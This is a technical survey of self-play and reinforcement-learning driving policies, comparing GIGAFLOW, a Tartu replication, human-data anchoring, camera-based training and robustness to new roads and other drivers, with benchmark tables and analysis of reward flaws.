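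- **Vehicle properties.** Lengths range from 0.8 to 7 metres, so the same policy controls everything from pedestrians to trucks. Acceleration and steering response also vary.
- **Driver errors.** Up to 5% of the cars sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.
- **Traffic lights.** Their timing is random, and some are missing or always green.

After training, developers can make the same network drive cautiously by setting its weights accordingly.

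Most of this driving is uneventful and teaches the policy very little. GIGAFLOW discards the steps in which the action turned out about as well as expected, which are about 80% of the total. This more than doubled the training speed and, to the team's surprise, also produced a better policy. Discarding these steps and simulating so much driving both ease the problem of rare crashes. Even a policy that crashed once every 3 million km would have about 530 crashes in 1.6 billion km.

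The reward penalises crashes lightly. A route has at most four goals, worth 4 points in total, and even the most cautious setting deducts only 4 points for a crash at 10 metres per second. By the break-even test of Knox and colleagues, a car that had such a crash halfway through two out of three drives would score the same as a parked car, counting only goals and collisions. The trained policy crashes far less often, which supports the idea that a skilled driver has little to gain from taking risks.

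Some skills appeared only after extensive training. In one test, an obstruction forced several highway lanes to merge into one. After a billion steps, only the cars on the right got through. After 100 billion steps, or 90 million km, all the cars merged without incident. A junction where three streams of traffic had to merge without signals took the full trillion steps.

### What do 3 million kilometres between incidents mean?

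Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on several benchmarks without any further training:

| Test | Best earlier method | GIGAFLOW |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 routes, driving score | 90 | 93 |
| CARLA Longest6 routes, driving score | 83 | 92 |
| nuPlan with IDM traffic, score | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax with IDM traffic, runs with a collision | 4.6% | 0.4% |

The nuPlan and Waymax results are more impressive than the CARLA results because the policy had not been trained on those roads or on any human driving. The CARLA routes were closer to its training data, since GIGAFLOW trains on stretched, sheared and mirrored versions of eight CARLA maps.

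In a separate test in GIGAFLOW itself, the cars averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. An incident was any collision or departure from the road. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States, and one per 24,800 km in a study of San Francisco.

The comparison with humans favours GIGAFLOW in important ways. All 50 cars in each world were copies of the same policy with the most cautious collision setting. The team also removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion, restored normal traffic lights, and let the cars make 15 decisions per second instead of about three. However, the simulator counts minor contacts that nobody would report to the police.

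The Waymax test gives a very different rate. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios of eight seconds each, or 98 hours in total. After watching all the collisions, the team judged that the policy could have avoided only five, or one about every 20 hours. Most of the others happened because a simulated car drove into the policy's car or because two road users already overlapped when the scenario began. The recorded scenes may be harder than average, and faulty data or aggressive simulated drivers contributed to some of the five. Still, the difference between 20 hours and the 17.5 years found in self-play is so large that the self-play figure is weak evidence of how the policy would do among other drivers. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) warns that policies trained this way often overfit to their own behaviour.

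Training on this scale may not be necessary for a high benchmark score. The best planner in *CaRL* scored 93.1 on the same nuPlan test with a thousandth of GIGAFLOW's training data, though it had trained with the kind of traffic used in the test. More simulated driving also does not add situations that the simulator leaves out. *TerraZero* (2026), which presents a competing simulator, points out that GIGAFLOW has no construction zones, groups of crashed vehicles or jaywalking pedestrians.

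### The attempt in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues tried to build a similar system for Tartu, the Estonian city where they want to use it on a real car. They trained on a detailed map of the city, placing 32 vehicles at a time in random areas 200 metres across. Pedestrians followed fixed paths.

They compared two kinds of network. Deep Sets, similar to GIGAFLOW's network, summarises each group of objects separately, while a Transformer can relate every object to every other. Each trained for eight to ten days on a single graphics processor:

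| | Tartu, Deep Sets | Tartu, Transformer | GIGAFLOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network parameters | 0.6 million | 0.6 million | 6 million |
| Driving in training | 630 years | 57 years | 9,500 years |
| Training roads | One real city, 436 km of lanes | One real city, 436 km of lanes | Eight synthetic maps, 136 km |
| Driving score, CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| Route completion, same routes | 56% | 84% | 97% |
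| Waymax runs with a collision | 4.3% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

GIGAFLOW has about ten times as many parameters as the Tartu networks. Half of GIGAFLOW's parameters belong to a separate network that estimates values, so the network that drives is about five times larger than the Tartu ones.

The Tartu Transformer lost most of its CARLA points by breaking traffic rules. Its collision rate with vehicles and pedestrians in CARLA was broadly similar to GIGAFLOW's, although it did worse in Waymax. Across both Tartu networks, the cars also left the planned route in 45% of scenarios and got stuck in 17%. In some cases a car pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming vehicle, both braked, and neither gave way.

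Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations by the Transformer. In about 84% of them, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. Their simulator allows this, but CARLA counts it as a violation if the car is not yet fully inside the intersection. Three such violations would reduce the score for a completed route from 100 to 34, even though the car had followed the rule it learned.

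In the other 16%, about 18 cases, the car swerved into the oncoming lane to get around the stop line, which covered only its own lane. With the weights used in the tests, the car lost 1 point for crossing the line on red, but only about 0.25 points per second for driving against traffic. A quick detour therefore carried a smaller penalty than crossing the line, and it brought the car to its next waypoint sooner than waiting. GIGAFLOW rarely ran red lights, even though its penalty seems to have worked in much the same way. Sisask and colleagues have no explanation for this.

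The map did not distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs, so the reward did not require the car to stop. In 62% of the 117 violations reviewed, the car had no one to give way to. In 24% it gave way but stopped in the wrong place, and in 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

The team also set up 63 encounters in Tartu between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. None ended in a collision, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. Hiding the stop line changed the outcome only once. The cars had learned to avoid each other but not who has right of way, which could be dangerous with a human driver who expects priority.

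When a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk, the car stopped in 39% of cases. When the pedestrian was already crossing, the car usually passed behind them, but in 15% of cases it drove across in front of them.

These results cannot show how much of the gap to GIGAFLOW comes from scale, because the map, network, reward and amount of training all differed. In early trials, larger networks made little difference. Sisask and colleagues recommend both more training and more explicit guidance, such as extra penalties or examples of human driving.

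More practice alone is unlikely to teach a car to stop at an empty intersection if its reward gives it no reason to. But an explicit cost limit can have the same flaw as a reward. If the cost had counted crossings of the same stop line, it would not have counted the detour through the oncoming lane either. A separate rule against entering that lane at an intersection would have covered it. Neither GIGAFLOW nor the Tartu study tested a cost limit or a safety layer on top of self-play, so it is unclear how much either would add.

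### Keeping the policy close to human driving

Human driving data can teach conventions that are hard to write into a reward. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained purely by self-play may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people, so it adds a reward for driving like a model of human drivers. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) instead adds a small amount of recorded human driving to self-play.

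The Waymo study by Lu and colleagues is an earlier example of this combination, without self-play. In simplified form, training maximises

J_R(π) + μ × E[log π(human action | state)]

The reward penalises collisions and leaving the road. The second term, weighted by μ, increases with the probability that the policy gives to what the human driver did. The recordings provide plenty of guidance in ordinary traffic but little in rare situations, where the reward matters more. Training this way led to fewer failures than either method alone.

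That policy received positions and speeds from software that had already processed the sensor data. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAD*, applied the same idea to a policy that drives from camera images. They reconstructed recorded streets with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs and can show it from positions the recording car never occupied. Training has three stages:

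1. The network learns to recognise lanes, signals and other road users from labelled images.
2. It learns to imitate human drivers.
3. It drives through reconstructions of dangerous, crowded scenes, alternating between reinforcement learning and further imitation.

The reward in the third stage consists of four penalties: for hitting a moving object, for hitting a fixed object, for straying too far from the human driver's path, and for turning too far from the driver's heading. Any of these events ends the episode. Training uses the penalty for hitting moving objects to correct only the car's speed, and the other three penalties to correct only its steering.

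*RAD* had about a third of the collision rate of methods based on imitation alone, in reconstructed scenes it had not trained on. But the scenes used log replay, in which other road users repeat their recorded movements, so the policy could not learn how they would respond to it. The penalties for leaving the human driver's path also discourage large evasive manoeuvres, even when one would prevent a crash.

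### Can self-play work with cameras?

Photorealistic images are too slow to produce for billions of steps, so *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) uses simple images in which vehicles are boxes and lanes are flat strips. Its simulator, Gigapixel, handles 50,000 vehicle steps per second on one graphics processor.

Even at that speed, training a large network from images by reinforcement learning would take too long. Instead, a small "teacher" first learns by self-play using exact positions, as in GIGAFLOW, for 25 billion steps. A camera-based "student" then drives all the vehicles, and the teacher shows what it would have done in each situation the student reaches. This is the DAgger method for imitation learning, with a trained policy in place of the human expert. In a test with a smaller network, this method reached a given score in about 3,000 times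 fewer steps than reinforcement learning from images.

Finally, the student learns to interpret real photographs by training on pairs of real and simplified images of the same scene. The part of the network that plans the driving stays fixed during this stage.

The team tested the result in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator built from real recordings. The score runs from 0 to 100:

| Training method, same network | HUGSIM score |
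|---|---|
| Imitation of human drivers | 20.7 |
| Imitation of the teacher, without practice | 18.6 |
| Teacher corrects one student-driven car | 30.1 |
| Teacher corrects students driving all the cars | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came from letting the student drive and make mistakes. Letting it control all the cars added only about three points. With a stronger network that compares several possible paths, self-play scored 38.5 and imitation of human drivers scored 35.7.

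The self-play policy did worse than the imitation policy in the most extreme scenes, where other vehicles try to cause a collision (21.6 against 32.5). Rowe and colleagues found that the imitation policy often escaped by driving fast, while the self-play policy gave way and got stuck. Over the whole test, the self-play policy collided at an average of 1.95 metres per second, compared with 5.27 for the imitation policy. The lower speed should make injuries less severe, but the self-play policy completed only half of the route on average.

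Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TerraTransfer*, also separate learning to drive from learning to see. Their teacher drove 2.4 billion km in self-play, more than GIGAFLOW's policy. They trained a camera system to produce the same internal signals and actions as the teacher, using about 51 hours of recorded images. In HUGSIM, the camera policy scored 49 and the teacher, which received exact positions, scored 52. These scores are not comparable with those of Rowe and colleagues, because *TerraTransfer* used a different set of scenes and changed two of the measures. One older imitation planner scored 36 in this version of the test and 24 in the version Rowe and colleagues used.

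The small difference between student and teacher suggests that perception was not the main difficulty in this test, since the teacher scored far from perfect even with exact positions. But the simulator in which the teacher learned to drive has no brake lights or hand signals, and only partly supports traffic lights. Xiong and colleagues plan to teach such visual cues with real driving data.

A teacher with exact positions can also teach unsafe behaviour. If its data show that no car is hidden behind a building, it can speed up towards the corner, and the student may learn to do the same without being able to see whether the road is clear. *Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using reinforcement learning directly on simplified camera images. A faster renderer and images of only 96 by 54 pixels from each of four cameras keep the computation manageable. The resulting policy,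 Alberti, trained for 50 billion steps, or about 35 million km.

In tests at blind corners, Alberti slowed down whether or not a car was hidden there, while a comparison policy given exact positions accelerated when the hidden road was empty. Alberti learned this caution without a specific reward for it, which is good evidence that practice can produce safe habits if the simulator limits what the car can see.

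On new drives in CARLA towns, however, Alberti was less safe overall. This table compares it with two policies that received exact positions, one of which lacked some information that a camera cannot provide, such as other vehicles' speeds:

| Policy | At-fault collisions | Red-light violations | Distance between infractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact positions, all information | 4.3% | 0.9% | 34 km |
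| Exact positions, reduced information | 3.7% | 0.9% | 27 km |
| Alberti (cameras) | 6.0% | 5.8% | 12 km |

Yin and colleagues suggest that Alberti misses red lights because they cover only a few pixels. On road layouts from the Waymo dataset, which contained no traffic lights, Alberti had at-fault collisions in 0.6% of cases, compared with 1.5% and 2.9% for the other two policies. That test also used simplified images, and Alberti has not yet driven from real ones.

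The distances between infractions are far shorter than GIGAFLOW's 3 million km, even for the policies with exact positions. The results are not directly comparable, because the infractions include red-light violations and the policies trained over about 1/45 of the distance. But the simulator follows GIGAFLOW's design closely, and its policies still committed an infraction every few dozen kilometres after tens of millions of kilometres of training.

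## Do the policies still work on roads they were not trained on?

**Distribution shift** is a difference between the situations in a policy's training and those it meets later. A new road can differ in at least five ways, each of which can upset an unprotected left turn:

- **Geometry.** The streets may meet at an angle, or the car may have to cross three oncoming lanes instead of one.
- **Traffic density.** Heavier traffic leaves fewer gaps that are long enough.
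- **Rules.** In Singapore, where people drive on the left, it is the right turn that crosses oncoming traffic.
- **Vehicle dynamics.** From 10 metres per second, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in about 6 metres. If a wet road allows only 4 m/s², it needs 12.5 metres.
- **Sensors.** A different camera or a low sun changes the policy's input even if the traffic stays the same.

Most experiments change several conditions at once. When Keswani and Bhattacharyya swapped Waymo and nuPlan scenarios, for example, both the roads and the amount of traffic changed, so the results cannot show which caused the extra failures.

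### How a policy can memorise a scene

Suppose training uses a single left turn in which the oncoming car always clears the intersection after three seconds. One policy tracks the car and turns once it has passed, while another turns after three seconds whether or not the car has passed. Both earn the same reward, so training does not favour the first. In a new scene where the car takes five seconds, the second policy pulls out in front of it.

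A network with memory can count the steps until the other car has left the intersection, and one without memory can learn an approach speed that happens to bring it there just after the car has left. With 1,000 scenes, each with its own timing, memorising would mean recognising every scene and storing its timing, whereas the single rule of watching the other car works in all of them.

*Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2020) notes that researchers often train and test reinforcement learning policies in the same environment, such as a single video game, so they don't notice when a policy has memorised it. In the paper's simulator, policies trained on a few maps crashed frequently on new ones. Policies could also overfit to one traffic density.

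### Generated roads and real ones

That simulator was the predecessor of MetaDrive. To generate a road, the simulator randomly picks a building block (such as a curve), varies its dimensions and attaches it to a free end of the existing road. If the new block overlaps the road, the simulator tries another, and after repeated failures it removes the previous block and continues from there.

*MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) used this generator for an early test of how the number of training maps affects driving on new roads. Policies trained on a single map did much better on that map than on new ones. As the number of training maps grew, success on new maps rose, crashes fell and the gap eventually closed. This held for both learning algorithms tested, with five training runs each.

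They then tested the policies on 100 real scenes from the Waymo dataset. Training on more generated maps made no difference, but replacing some of the generated scenes with real ones helped, even with the total kept at 100 training scenes. So variety helps only if it includes the differences that matter on the new roads. However, the traffic changed along with the roads. Vehicles followed a car-following formula on the generated maps and repeated recorded movements in the real scenes, so the policies may have failed because of the traffic and not the road shapes.

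### From 10 maps to 50,000

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (June 2026) describes a much larger experiment with real maps. The team trained policies by self-play on between 10 and 50,000 scenes from the Waymo dataset. Each scene supplied a map, starting positions and destinations. The reward was 1 point for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Training took 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving.

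For the test, the policy controlled one car among replayed traffic. A collision counted as the car's fault if the other vehicle was in front of it and the car was moving towards that vehicle. The table gives at-fault collision rates on 200 difficult scenes that were not used in training, for policies trained without human driving data and for policies that also learned from a small amount of it:

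| Training maps | No human driving | 30 minutes of human driving | 3 hours of human driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% | 24.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% | 2.8% |

For policies trained without human data, increasing the number of training maps from 10 to 50,000 cut at-fault collisions by almost 90%. Most of the improvement came between 100 and 1,000 maps, and there was no clear gain beyond 10,000. Small differences in the table mean little, because the ten runs of each scene are not independent tests and the listed settings include only one random seed for training.

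Human driving data did not make up for having few maps. With 10 maps and three hours of human driving, the car still caused a collision in about 40% of the scenes.

### How 30 minutes of human driving changes the policy

The method for adding human data is called anchoring, and it has two stages:

1. Train a network by behaviour cloning on recordings of human driving. For each situation, this network, the **anchor**, gives a probability for every action. The team then freezes it.
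2. Train a new policy by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the anchor's probabilities.

In simplified form, the second stage maximises

J_R(π) − λ × E[D(τ, π)]

where τ is the anchor, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of action probabilities, and λ is a fixed weight of 0.075. (Here λ is not a Lagrange multiplier, because training does not adjust it.) Suppose the anchor would yield with probability 80% and go with 20%. If the policy yields half the time, D is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. If it yields only 5% of the time, D is about 1.9, so the penalty is ten times as large. The policy can still depart from human habits where this earns enough reward.

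The penalty applies in the situations the policy itself reaches, so it still guides the policy after a mistake. The anchor does not have to drive well. The anchor trained on 30 minutes of recordings completed 37% of test scenes without colliding or leaving the road, but the policy trained with it completed 97%.

The main experiment used 10,000 randomly chosen scenes that were not in the training data, again with recorded traffic:

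| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal with neither a collision nor leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

The result without human data is 2.1% here and 4.9% in the previous table because the scenes differ. For the harder test, the team ranked 10,000 scenes by how often the recorded car's path crossed the paths of other road users, and kept the top 200. These include merges, unprotected turns and busy intersections. Adding 30 minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions to a third of the level without it on ordinary scenes, but only to about half on the difficult ones.

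Anchoring also made the car leave the road more often, so with 30 minutes of data the share of runs without any failure hardly changed. The stronger evidence for a safety benefit is the drop in severe collisions. The number of runs with an at-fault collision that changed the car's velocity by more than 24 km/h fell from about 50 in 10,000 without human data to about one with it. The anchored policy also drove more slowly, taking an average of 6.4 seconds per scene instead of 3.8, which probably explains part of the improvement.

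The 30 minutes include only the driving that the anchor learned from. The 50,000 scenes that supplied maps, starting positions and destinations add up to about 125 hours of recordings. They come from the same dataset as the test scenes, so the experiment does not show how the policy would do in a city outside the dataset.

### Practising on the map of a new city

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a policy can adapt to a new city without any recordings of people driving there. They first trained a policy to imitate human drivers in Boston. The policy then practised by self-play on maps of Singapore, while the training kept it close to the original Boston version. A simple program placed vehicles on the lanes and gave them destinations, using only the map, approximate speed limits and typical traffic density.

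The share of cars that reached their destination in Singapore rose from 42% to between 87% and 94%, depending on the stage of training. For a version that averaged 92%, failures in which the car left the road fell from 36.0% of all runs to 0.9%, and failures with a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from staying on unfamiliar roads. The collision figures leave out any runs in which the car collided but still reached its destination.

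Driving on the other side of the road explained little of the difficulty. When Wang and colleagues mirrored the Singapore maps so that traffic kept to the right, the Boston policy's success rate rose only from 42.3% to 44.0%. Still, in one test, a policy trained in Singapore kept to the left in Boston and hit an oncoming car head-on.

The move to Singapore explains only part of the original failure rate. The imitation policy reached its destination in just 56% of runs in Boston, so the change of city lowered its success rate by about 14 percentage points. Self-play later raised the rate by much more. Self-play in Boston also improved the results in Singapore, but by much less than practice on Singapore's maps.

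All the Singapore scenes come from one district, and the training and test scenes share its road network. The experiment therefore shows the value of training a policy on a map before it drives there, but it does not test whether the policy can handle roads it has never seen. The result is still useful to a company that maps each city before it starts a service.

### One CARLA town, then four others

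*DriveVLM-RL*, from March 2026, tested policies in new towns without further training. During training, part of the reward comes from AI models that relate images to text and assess how dangerous each scene looks. One model compares a view from above with descriptions of a clear road and of a crash. When a detector finds a pedestrian, cyclist or similar hazard, a larger model examines several camera images and describes the risk. After training, the car drives without these models, using a view from above, its own motion and the next 15 points on its route.

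The team trained each policy in CARLA's Town 2, a compact town with single-lane roads, among cars, pedestrians, motorcycles and bicycles. The strongest rival in the new towns was ChatScene-PPO, whose reward mainly penalises abrupt steering and acceleration. The results are averages over three training runs with ten routes each:

| Town | Success, DriveVLM-RL | Success, ChatScene-PPO | Collision speed, DriveVLM-RL | Collision speed, ChatScene-PPO |
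|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 2 (training town) | 57% | 40% | 1.8 km/h | 6.1 km/h |
| Town 1 | 3% | 30% | 1.6 km/h | 4.9 km/h |
| Town 3 | 10% | 10% | 11.0 km/h | 15.3 km/h |
| Town 4 | 7% | 10% | 3.6 km/h | 15.2 km/h |
| Town 5 | 3% | 7% | 3.6 km/h | 8.0 km/h |
| Average of the four new towns | 5.8% | 14.3% | 4.9 km/h | 10.8 km/h |

DriveVLM-RL had a higher success rate than ChatScene-PPO in Town 2, the training town, but in the new towns it completed 7 of 120 drives, compared with 17 for ChatScene-PPO. A developer who tested only in Town 2 would have chosen the policy that succeeded less often elsewhere. Testing only in Town 1 would also have been misleading, because ChatScene-PPO did three times as well on the simple streets there as in any other new town.

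In the new towns, DriveVLM-RL failed mostly because the car got stuck or strayed more than three metres from the centre of its lane. This happened in roughly two-thirds of the 120 drives, compared with less than a quarter of drives in Town 2. Collisions ended about 34 of the drives in the new towns.

The lower collision speed is a real advantage, and it is clearest in Town 1, where all three trained policies had collisions. The Town 2 figure is less certain. Its mean is 1.75 km/h with a standard deviation of 3.02, which is what two zeros and one value of 5.2 would give, so at least one of the three policies probably had no collisions there and was counted as zero.

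A separate test changed only the amount of traffic in Town 2, the training town. DriveVLM-RL succeeded in 70% of drives without other vehicles, 57% with the usual 20 vehicles and 33% with 40. Doubling the traffic reduced success much less than moving to a new town did. But the policy failed in 30% of drives even on empty roads, so it already had some difficulty following routes in the training town.

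Other CARLA policies have done much better in new towns, though in easier tests. DiDrive, for example, succeeded in 81% of episodes, but did not have to reach a destination. *CORAL* (Saleem and Kim, 2026) also trained a policy in one town, and it succeeded in 68% to 98% of episodes in seven others, but the routes were only 100 to 150 metres long and the surroundings were static. Removing the laser distances to nearby obstacles made no measurable difference, so the policy could succeed using only the route information, which describes the road relative to the car, such as how far the car is from its route and how sharply the road bends. This result shows that route following can carry over to new towns, but it does not show that the car would yield to other road users there.

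### What more scenes leave out

Adding scenes from the same source helps mainly with road shapes and traffic patterns that are common in that source. If a dangerous event, such as a driver coming the wrong way down a one-way street, appears once in 100,000 scenes, a random set of 50,000 has about a 61% chance of containing no example. Even a single example would be a tiny part of the training.

The paper on the number-of-maps experiment gives a similar explanation for its remaining collisions. The training scenes are short and contain few close encounters, so the policy rarely practises difficult situations. The paper suggests repeating difficult scenes more often, making some simulated drivers blind to others, and adding recordings of people who do not react to the car. Repeating scenes cannot help with an event that never occurs in the data. The other two methods can create new dangerous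 situations for training, but only of the kinds the designers choose.

Some gaps come from the simulator and would remain no matter how many maps were used. In the number-of-maps experiment, the policy received no information about traffic lights, so it could not learn to stop at red lights. The Tartu policies had a similar problem with stop signs.

The same applies to vehicle dynamics and sensors. The policies in that experiment always had a braking limit of 8 m/s² and received positions from recordings that software had already processed. Training on more maps would not prepare them for ice or a pedestrian hidden by glare. Developers can vary braking and add sensor errors during training, as GIGAFLOW does in part, but they have to choose which errors to include and how large to make them.

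Maps can also be incomplete. Wang and colleagues found that their method gave too little practice with roadside parking and with access areas missing from the map. They also note that maps contain little information about local driving customs.

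## Do the policies still work among drivers who behave differently?

Driving customs matter because a policy that learns by trial and error adapts to the habits of the simulated drivers around it. Suppose that in the left turn, waiting for a safe gap earns a reward of 7, cutting in front of an oncoming car earns 10 if that car brakes in time, and a crash earns −50. If every simulated driver brakes in time, cutting in is always better. If a share x of drivers react too late, cutting in earns 10 − 60x on average, which is less than 7 once x exceeds 5%. A policy trained only among drivers who brake in time cannot learn this. In traffic where one driver in ten reacts too late, it would keep cutting in and crash in about one turn in ten.

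Conversely, a policy trained among simulated drivers who never give way learns to wait for a long gap, which may never come in dense traffic.

### What the Intelligent Driver Model leaves out

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) comes from research on traffic jams. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, introduced it in 2000 to reproduce congestion on German freeways. One advantage they list is that its cars do not crash. The acceleration formula given earlier compares the actual gap to the car ahead with a desired gap s*, which the full model defines as:

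s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

The three terms are a minimum distance s₀, the distance covered at speed v in a following time T, and an allowance that grows with the closing speed Δv. The constant a is the maximum acceleration, and b is a comfortable rate of braking.

Suppose the ego vehicle turns across the lane 25 metres in front of a car controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and travelling at 10 m/s, and the simulator treats the ego vehicle as a stationary car ahead. With a desired speed of 15 m/s, s₀ = 1 metre, T = 1.5 seconds, a = 1 m/s² and b = 3 m/s², the desired gap s* is about 45 metres, and the IDM car immediately brakes at 2.4 m/s². Stopping within 25 metres takes only 2 m/s², so there is no crash. A human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react has 10 metres left and must brake at 5 m/s². One who takes 2 seconds must brake at 10 m/s², which is about the limit on a dry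 road.

*Delays, Inaccuracies and Anticipation in Microscopic Traffic Models*, by Treiber, Kesting and Helbing, identifies three simplifications in such formulas: simulated drivers react instantly, judge distances and speeds perfectly, and watch only the car directly ahead. Real drivers react late and make errors of judgement, but they also look several cars ahead and anticipate. These effects largely cancelled out in simulated freeway traffic, which justifies using the simple formula to study jams, but not to test a left turn, where one late reaction is enough to cause a crash.

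The formula also does not cover negotiation at a junction. Peng and colleagues show an IDM car that keeps to the centre of its lane and forces its way through where a human would yield or steer slightly around the other vehicle. A policy trained among such cars learns to get in front early, as in the lane changes described earlier.

### Eight kinds of traffic

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, published in May 2026, introduces BehaviorBench, a benchmark that measures how much policies depend on the traffic around them. Distelzweig and colleagues built it partly because they consider the common nuPlan test too easy. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner from earlier comparisons, scores 92 out of 100 on that test even though it cannot change lanes. It follows its lane at one of 15 candidate speeds and rejects those that lead to a collision.

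BehaviorBench has two sets of 1,000 scenarios from the Waymo dataset. One is a random sample, and the other, the interactive set, contains the scenarios with the highest interaction scores. The score rises with the number of road users whose recorded paths cross the ego vehicle's path, the time spent less than three seconds from a collision, and the amount of braking and steering near others. It is halved if the route needs no turn or lane change.

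The other vehicles can behave in eight ways. They can follow the IDM, repeat their recorded movements, use SMART, the network trained to imitate recorded traffic, or use a policy trained by self-play with a simple reward for reaching the goal without colliding or leaving the road. The other four behaviours come from a second self-play network, which receives its reward weights as an input. These are aggressive, normal and cautious driving, and a mixture of all three types of driver.

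A run scores zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise the score is

0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × alignment with the lane + 0.3 × closeness to the lane centre

with each part between 0 and 1. The published scores multiply this by 100. These are results on the interactive set for PDM-Closed, for the simple self-play policy, and for a hybrid of the two:

| Other drivers | Score: rules | Score: self-play | Score: hybrid | At-fault collisions: self-play | At-fault collisions: hybrid |
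|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy trained the same way | 29 | 59 | 74 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| SMART | 30 | 47 | 63 | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| Aggressive | 21 | 46 | 53 | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| IDM | 24 | 45 | 57 | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| Normal | 14 | 43 | 47 | 5.0% | 2.8% |
| Mixed | 13 | 43 | 45 | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| Cautious | 8 | 40 | 39 | 5.1% | 3.6% |
| Replayed human drivers | 21 | 37 | 52 | 21.2% | 11.5% |

The self-play and hybrid scores are averages over three training runs, while the collision rates appear to come from one. The self-play policy scores only 59 even among other self-play cars, because its driving is uncomfortable and it strays from the lane centre. It reached its goal in 97% of runs among those cars, compared with 80% among IDM cars and 64% among replayed drivers.

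More training did not close the gap in collision rates between driving among copies of the policy and driving among IDM cars. During 100 billion training steps, or about 320 years of driving, collisions among copies stayed close to zero. Collisions among IDM cars remained about ten times as frequent and did not steadily decline. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane position, widened the gap.

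### How much of the drop is the policy's fault?

The self-play policy's at-fault collision rate was eight times as high among IDM cars as among self-play cars. Self-play cars are good at avoiding collisions, so any planner can drive among them more safely. PDM-Closed never trained with them, yet its rate was also lower among them, at 0.9% compared with 1.7% among IDM cars. Since its rate only about doubled among IDM cars, the difference in traffic can explain only part of the self-play policy's increase.

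*WorldOcc* (2026) shows the same effect with a reference car that follows the recorded human path. The car's score fell from 0.86 in recorded traffic to 0.80 in ordinary reactive traffic and 0.75 in adversarial traffic, even though it had no learned policy that could overfit.

Replayed drivers cannot react to the ego vehicle. The scoring rule does not blame the ego vehicle when a replayed car hits it from behind, but usually does when a replayed car crosses in front of it and they collide, even if the real driver would have slowed down. The jump to 21% may therefore reflect the test as much as the policy. However, when SMART controlled the ego vehicle, it caused fewer collisions in replayed traffic (8.7%) than among IDM cars (14.3%), probably because it drives more like the people in the recordings.

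The rise from 0.5% to between 3.6% and 5.1% in the six kinds of traffic that react is the stronger evidence of overfitting. None of the eight kinds of traffic consists of people reacting to the ego vehicle. SMART comes closest, but it is a model and makes mistakes. The benchmark also has no traffic lights or stop signs.

When Wang and colleagues adapted a Boston policy to Singapore, they found less dependence on familiar partners. They tested the adapted policies in replayed traffic and alongside policies from separate training runs, and the gains from self-play persisted in both tests. Separate runs of the same method can still produce similar drivers, so the second test mainly rules out reliance on conventions that arise within a single run.

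### Rules first, learned policy second

The hybrid planner relies on rules in routine traffic and uses the self-play policy when the rules find no way forward:

1. Predict the other vehicles' paths, assuming that they keep their present speed and direction.
2. Generate and score the 15 candidate plans of PDM-Closed. If any scores above zero, carry out the best one.
3. If all of them would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress, take the eight actions that the self-play policy rates as most likely.
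4. Simulate each for one second and carry out the one with the best result.

The hybrid had fewer at-fault collisions than the self-play policy in every kind of traffic. Its higher scores come largely from smoother driving. Among IDM cars, it reached the goal slightly less often (77% against 80%) but stayed in its lane much better.

Its advantage shrinks to two points in mixed traffic and disappears in cautious traffic, where it reached the goal in 60% of runs, compared with 70% for the self-play policy. Cautious drivers wait at junctions and block the way, and PDM-Closed scores only 8 among them. The prediction in step 1 is also poorly suited to this traffic because it assumes that nobody will respond to the ego vehicle. Simulating further ahead in step 4 lowered the hybrid's interactive scores, and Distelzweig and colleagues attribute this drop to the same assumption.

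On the standard nuPlan test, the hybrid scored 92.5, PDM-Closed 92.1 and the self-play policy 67. A developer using only that test would see almost no reason to add a learned policy.

### Training among more varied drivers

One remedy is to vary the drivers in training. *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) modified the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) so that some cars cooperate more than others and change their behaviour over time. *Learning to Navigate Intersections with Unsupervised Driver Trait Inference* (2021) used two types of driver at a T-junction. Conservative drivers yield when the ego vehicle moves in front of them, while aggressive ones ignore it and collide. A policy in such traffic has to infer each driver's type, but it still encounters only the types that the designers wrote.

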